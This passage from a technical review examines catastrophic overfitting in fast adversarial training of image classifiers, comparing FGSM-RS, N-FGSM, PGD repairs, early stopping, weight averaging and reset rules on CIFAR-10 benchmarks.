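The long schedule improved N-FGSM by only 0.4 points, even with the best epoch selected. FGSM-RS gained two points from long training with repairs, but on a ResNet-18, N-FGSM comes within 0.3 points of the repaired FGSM-RS in 30 epochs without repairs. Switching to N-FGSM there helps about as much as the longer schedule and takes less time.

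### How much depends on the seed?

In Li's experiment, the seed determined when a run collapsed, and therefore how robust the network became before that. With otherwise identical settings, some runs collapsed before epoch 50 and others lasted almost until epoch 70. Chen and colleagues' ten FGSM-RS runs on a piecewise schedule varied similarly, averaging four points below the best run.

The most systematic record of long runs is the benchmark by Pan and Yao, which includes 21 methods with three seeds each. Pan searched its published epoch-by-epoch curves for collapses, using three conditions:

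- accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls by more than 30 points in one epoch;
- it stays below 10% for the next three epochs;
- accuracy under FGSM stays above 30%.

On CIFAR-10, Pan counted 11 collapsed runs out of 63, or about one in six. The count combines all the methods, so it does not give a failure rate for FGSM-RS, which had only three runs and can account for at most three of the collapses. The conditions also leave out brief collapses like the one Li and colleagues found in a run that looked successful.

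The benchmark's final scores are not conclusive either, because Pan and Yao kept the best version of each network and averaged the weights over time. The averaged weights often stay robust after the current weights have collapsed. In seven of the 11 runs, the averaged weights never collapsed during the 100 epochs, and in the other four they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did.

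A seed that works in one experiment may not work in another, even with the same method. Pan found that taking extra measurements during training changed which seeds led to collapse, because the measurements altered the sequence of random numbers. Before a safeguard was added, Pan's own one-step method collapsed with two of four CIFAR-10 seeds and did very well with the other two.

Most studies of fast training use three to five seeds, which is enough to compare average accuracies but not to show that a method is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in ten collapses, a study would need 29 runs without a collapse, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

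## Can the collapse be caught and repaired during training?

A collapse is usually easy to detect, because a collapsed network fails under PGD even on its training images. Wong and colleagues therefore ran a five-step PGD attack from one starting point on a single training batch at the end of each epoch, and stopped training if accuracy had suddenly dropped.

The check takes almost no time. It adds five backward passes to an epoch of FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10, which has 391 batches and already needs about 780. Accuracy measured on one batch of 128 images is noisy, with a standard error of about four points at 40% accuracy, but that error is small compared with a fall to zero.

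Wong and colleagues write in the notes to their code that early stopping avoids all the causes of failure they list. Stopping early preserves some robustness, but the resulting networks are much worse than those from runs that never collapse.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM-RS with a step of 16/255, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
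| FGSM-RS with a step of 10/255, full run | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |

The stopped runs lose six to seven points of robust accuracy and about 13 points of clean accuracy. Much of this loss probably comes from missing the final epochs at low learning rates, which normally improve accuracy a good deal. Judging by the training times, the runs ended after about 19 and 22 of the planned 30 epochs, when the cyclic learning rate was still around half its peak or higher.

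Andriushchenko and Flammarion also consider early stopping only a partial solution, since the early-stopped networks fall further behind PGD training as the radius grows.

### Repairing the network with PGD

Li and colleagues turned their PGD repairs into a full training method, which repeats three steps:

1. Train on 20 batches with FGSM-RS.
2. Measure accuracy under PGD on a randomly chosen batch of held-out images.
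3. If accuracy is more than 10 points lower than at the previous check, train on the next 20 batches with ten-step PGD. Otherwise, continue with FGSM-RS.

For CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy is lower to begin with, they reduced the threshold to five points.

A 10-point threshold is tight for such a small sample. If the held-out batch has 128 images, chance alone would produce a drop of that size in about one in 20 checks. The method may therefore train on PGD examples fairly often when no collapse has occurred, which could explain some of its advantage over FGSM-RS.

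The rule could also miss a gradual collapse because it compares each check only with the previous one. For example, a fall of 33 points spread evenly over 75 batches would be about nine points per check, just below the threshold.

A network repaired with PGD might resist only PGD, so Li and colleagues tested one against three attacks immediately after it recovered. Its accuracy was 39.41% under PGD-50-10, 41.05% under Carlini-Wagner (which uses a different loss), and 38.68% under FAB. The repair was therefore not specific to PGD, but all three attacks use gradients, so a gradient-free attack would have been a useful addition.

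### Finishing with PGD

Networks trained with the repaired FGSM-RS were still less robust than those trained with PGD, so Li and colleagues also tried it as a warm-up for PGD training. They trained for 70 epochs with repaired FGSM-RS and then switched to PGD, shortly before the second cut in the learning rate. The best network came at epoch 78, after fewer than ten epochs of PGD training.

The idea came from earlier work that began PGD training with a few epochs of FGSM. Early in training, a network is vulnerable to almost any attack, so a weak attack can be as useful as a strong one. Li and colleagues weakened the attack further by halving its radius to 4/255 during the warm-up. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs and tested with PGD-50-10.

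| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, 30 epochs | 83.41% | 46.14% | 12 |
| Repaired FGSM-RS | 83.54% | 48.43% | 28 |
| Repaired FGSM-RS, then PGD | 83.18% | 53.09% | 41 |
| PGD throughout | 83.43% | 51.74% | 166 |

The warm-up method was more robust than PGD training and took a quarter of the time. The smaller starting radius explains only part of its lead, because PGD training with the same change of radius reached 52.14%. On a wide network, the warm-up method was again about one point ahead, at 55.13% against 54.10% for PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet, the two were practically tied, at 21.82% and 21.62%, but PGD training took 3.5 times as long.

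The repairs probably contributed little to this result. At 4/255, even plain FGSM trains on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs without collapsing, so there may have been few collapses to repair during the warm-up. Li and colleagues did not report results for the same schedule without repairs, which would have settled the question. Either way, a short period of PGD at the end seems to give most of the benefit of using PGD throughout.

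### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging can limit the damage with less computation. A running average of the weights smooths out the large steps that a network takes at a high learning rate, so it can replace some of the low-rate training that early stopping cuts off.

In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried weight averaging with FGSM-RS on a long training schedule. The best ordinary checkpoint had 41.26% accuracy under 50-step PGD, and the best averaged one had 50.55%. By the end of training, both networks were at 0%, the averaged one because it had gradually taken in the collapsed weights.

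To prevent this, Jia and colleagues divided the network's accuracy on its training attacks by its accuracy on clean images. This ratio is normally well below one. If it gets close to one, the training attack has stopped working, and their method gives the current weights less influence on the average. With this change, the final averaged network had 50.76% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 46.57% under AutoAttack.

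*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler version that leaves the average unchanged whenever the ratio is too high. It ended with 46.53% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.62% clean accuracy, and added about one minute to a 51-minute run.

This approach needs no PGD attack, and the signal is large, since accuracy under FGSM can double when a network collapses. But the method protects only the average, so the network being trained still collapses, and unless it recovers, the rest of the run doesn't improve the average.

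### Where do the weights go?

To examine what happens to the weights during a collapse, Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. The collapse took about 75 batches.

Between the last healthy checkpoint and the first collapsed one, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout. (Pan first had to recompute the averaged network's batch normalisation statistics on training images. With the old statistics, it did no better than chance.)

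Pan then followed the straight line from the averaged weights $\bar w$ to the current weights $w$:

$$w(t) = \bar w + t\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At each point on the line, Pan recomputed the training attack and measured the training loss and the accuracy under PGD. The experiment covered 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, the network lost between 69% and 77% of its robust accuracy, mostly in the last 40% of the line.

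Training moves the weights in a given direction only if the loss slopes along that direction. Pan concluded that the weights drift away from the robust region almost at random, because the loss is nearly flat and doesn't pull them back. Averaging the weights over time should cancel most of such a drift.

The measurements show that no high barrier in the training loss separates robust weights from collapsed ones. They are weaker evidence that the loss is flat, because Pan trained with strong label smoothing. With a smoothing value of 0.4 and ten classes, the loss cannot fall below about 1.44 even for a perfect network, while pure guessing gives 2.30. A band of ±7.5% around a loss of 1.9 covers about a third of that range. A small percentage change in the loss could therefore be a considerable change in how well the network fits its training attack.

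Random drift also fits poorly with the timing, since plain FGSM collapsed at almost the same epoch with all three of Pan's seeds. Pan accepts that the drift in plain FGSM has a consistent direction, which eventually moves the average too. But if the training loss exerts almost no force, it is unclear what sets that direction.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's method replaces the current weights with their average when a collapse begins. After every epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, training continues from the averaged weights. The method allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart.

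The threshold comes from earlier runs. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, and in every collapse, the first abnormal epoch was at least 9.6 points below. The reset has to happen quickly because collapsed weights soon enter the average. At Pan's averaging rate, one epoch of new weights makes up about 17% of the average. In one run, a threshold of ten points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the final network had 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of eight, the same seed reached 50.61%.

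The full method averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over four seeds. This matches PGD training with weight averaging and is 0.35 points above NuAT, which had the best AutoAttack result of the fast methods in the earlier benchmark. Training took about an hour, compared with two hours for PGD.

But most of that robustness comes from the underlying training method, which is quite different from FGSM-RS. It applies the classification loss to clean images and adds two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Without resets, this method collapsed with two of the four seeds, ending at about 7.5%. With the other two, it did just as well as with resets, at 50.67%.

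With the reset rule, all four seeds finished above 50%, but the rule triggered in only one run. Another seed had collapsed without the rule and survived with it, but no reset took place, so the rule cannot have saved that run. A more likely cause is a different sequence of random numbers, since Pan found that adding measurements could change which seeds collapsed.

The clearest evidence for resetting therefore comes from one seed. Pan strengthened it with a control that reset the same seed at epoch 18 without any detection. This run reached 49.99%, so the reset itself seems to work if it comes at the right time. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

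The remedy does not work for plain FGSM. The network ended at 38.34% under AutoAttack, about the same as in the benchmark without resets. The average stayed robust during the collapse but deteriorated afterwards, so each reset started from a worse network. Without a limit, the rule triggered 68 resets in 100 epochs. Pan did not test the remedy on FGSM-RS, so it is still unproven there.

### Can a weak attack miss the collapse?

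All the PGD-based safeguards need an attack strong enough to reveal the collapse. In Pan's plain FGSM run, three PGD steps of 2/255 were too weak, and accuracy under them rose to 86% as the network collapsed.

One possible reason is that PGD usually tests only its final image. Three steps of 2/255 in the same direction move a pixel by 6/255, and *SORA* describes a collapsed network that resisted a step of 6/255 but not one of 2/255. An attack can therefore pass through the vulnerable region and end beyond it. Extra steps help when the gradient changes direction along the way. If the direction never changed, five steps of this size would produce the same image as FGSM after clipping.

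Wong and colleagues' five-step check worked in their own experiments. Each early-stopped result in the first table averages three runs. If the check had missed one collapse and that run had ended at 0%, the other two would have had to average at least 58% to produce the published figure. No ResNet-18 in these experiments came close to 58%, so the check must have caught all six collapses. Six successes are encouraging, but they don't rule out a miss rate as high as 39%.

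Even ten-step PGD does not always detect the collapse. One of Pan's two collapsed runs without resets still had 59% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images at the end of training, so the reset rule would have missed the collapse. On the test images, the same run had 25.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack.

Pan attributes the difference to the network having memorised the distribution of the held-out images. But the network never trained on those images, and the comparison changes the attack as well as the images. A ten-step attack that was too weak would produce the same pattern. Running 50-step PGD on the held-out images would show which explanation is right.

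A stronger check, using a 50-step attack on one batch per epoch, would add about 6% to the number of backward passes in FGSM-RS training. Sudden jumps in clean accuracy or in accuracy under the training attack are also warning signs. Pan's two collapsed networks had more than 92% clean accuracy, while those that did not collapse had about 80%.
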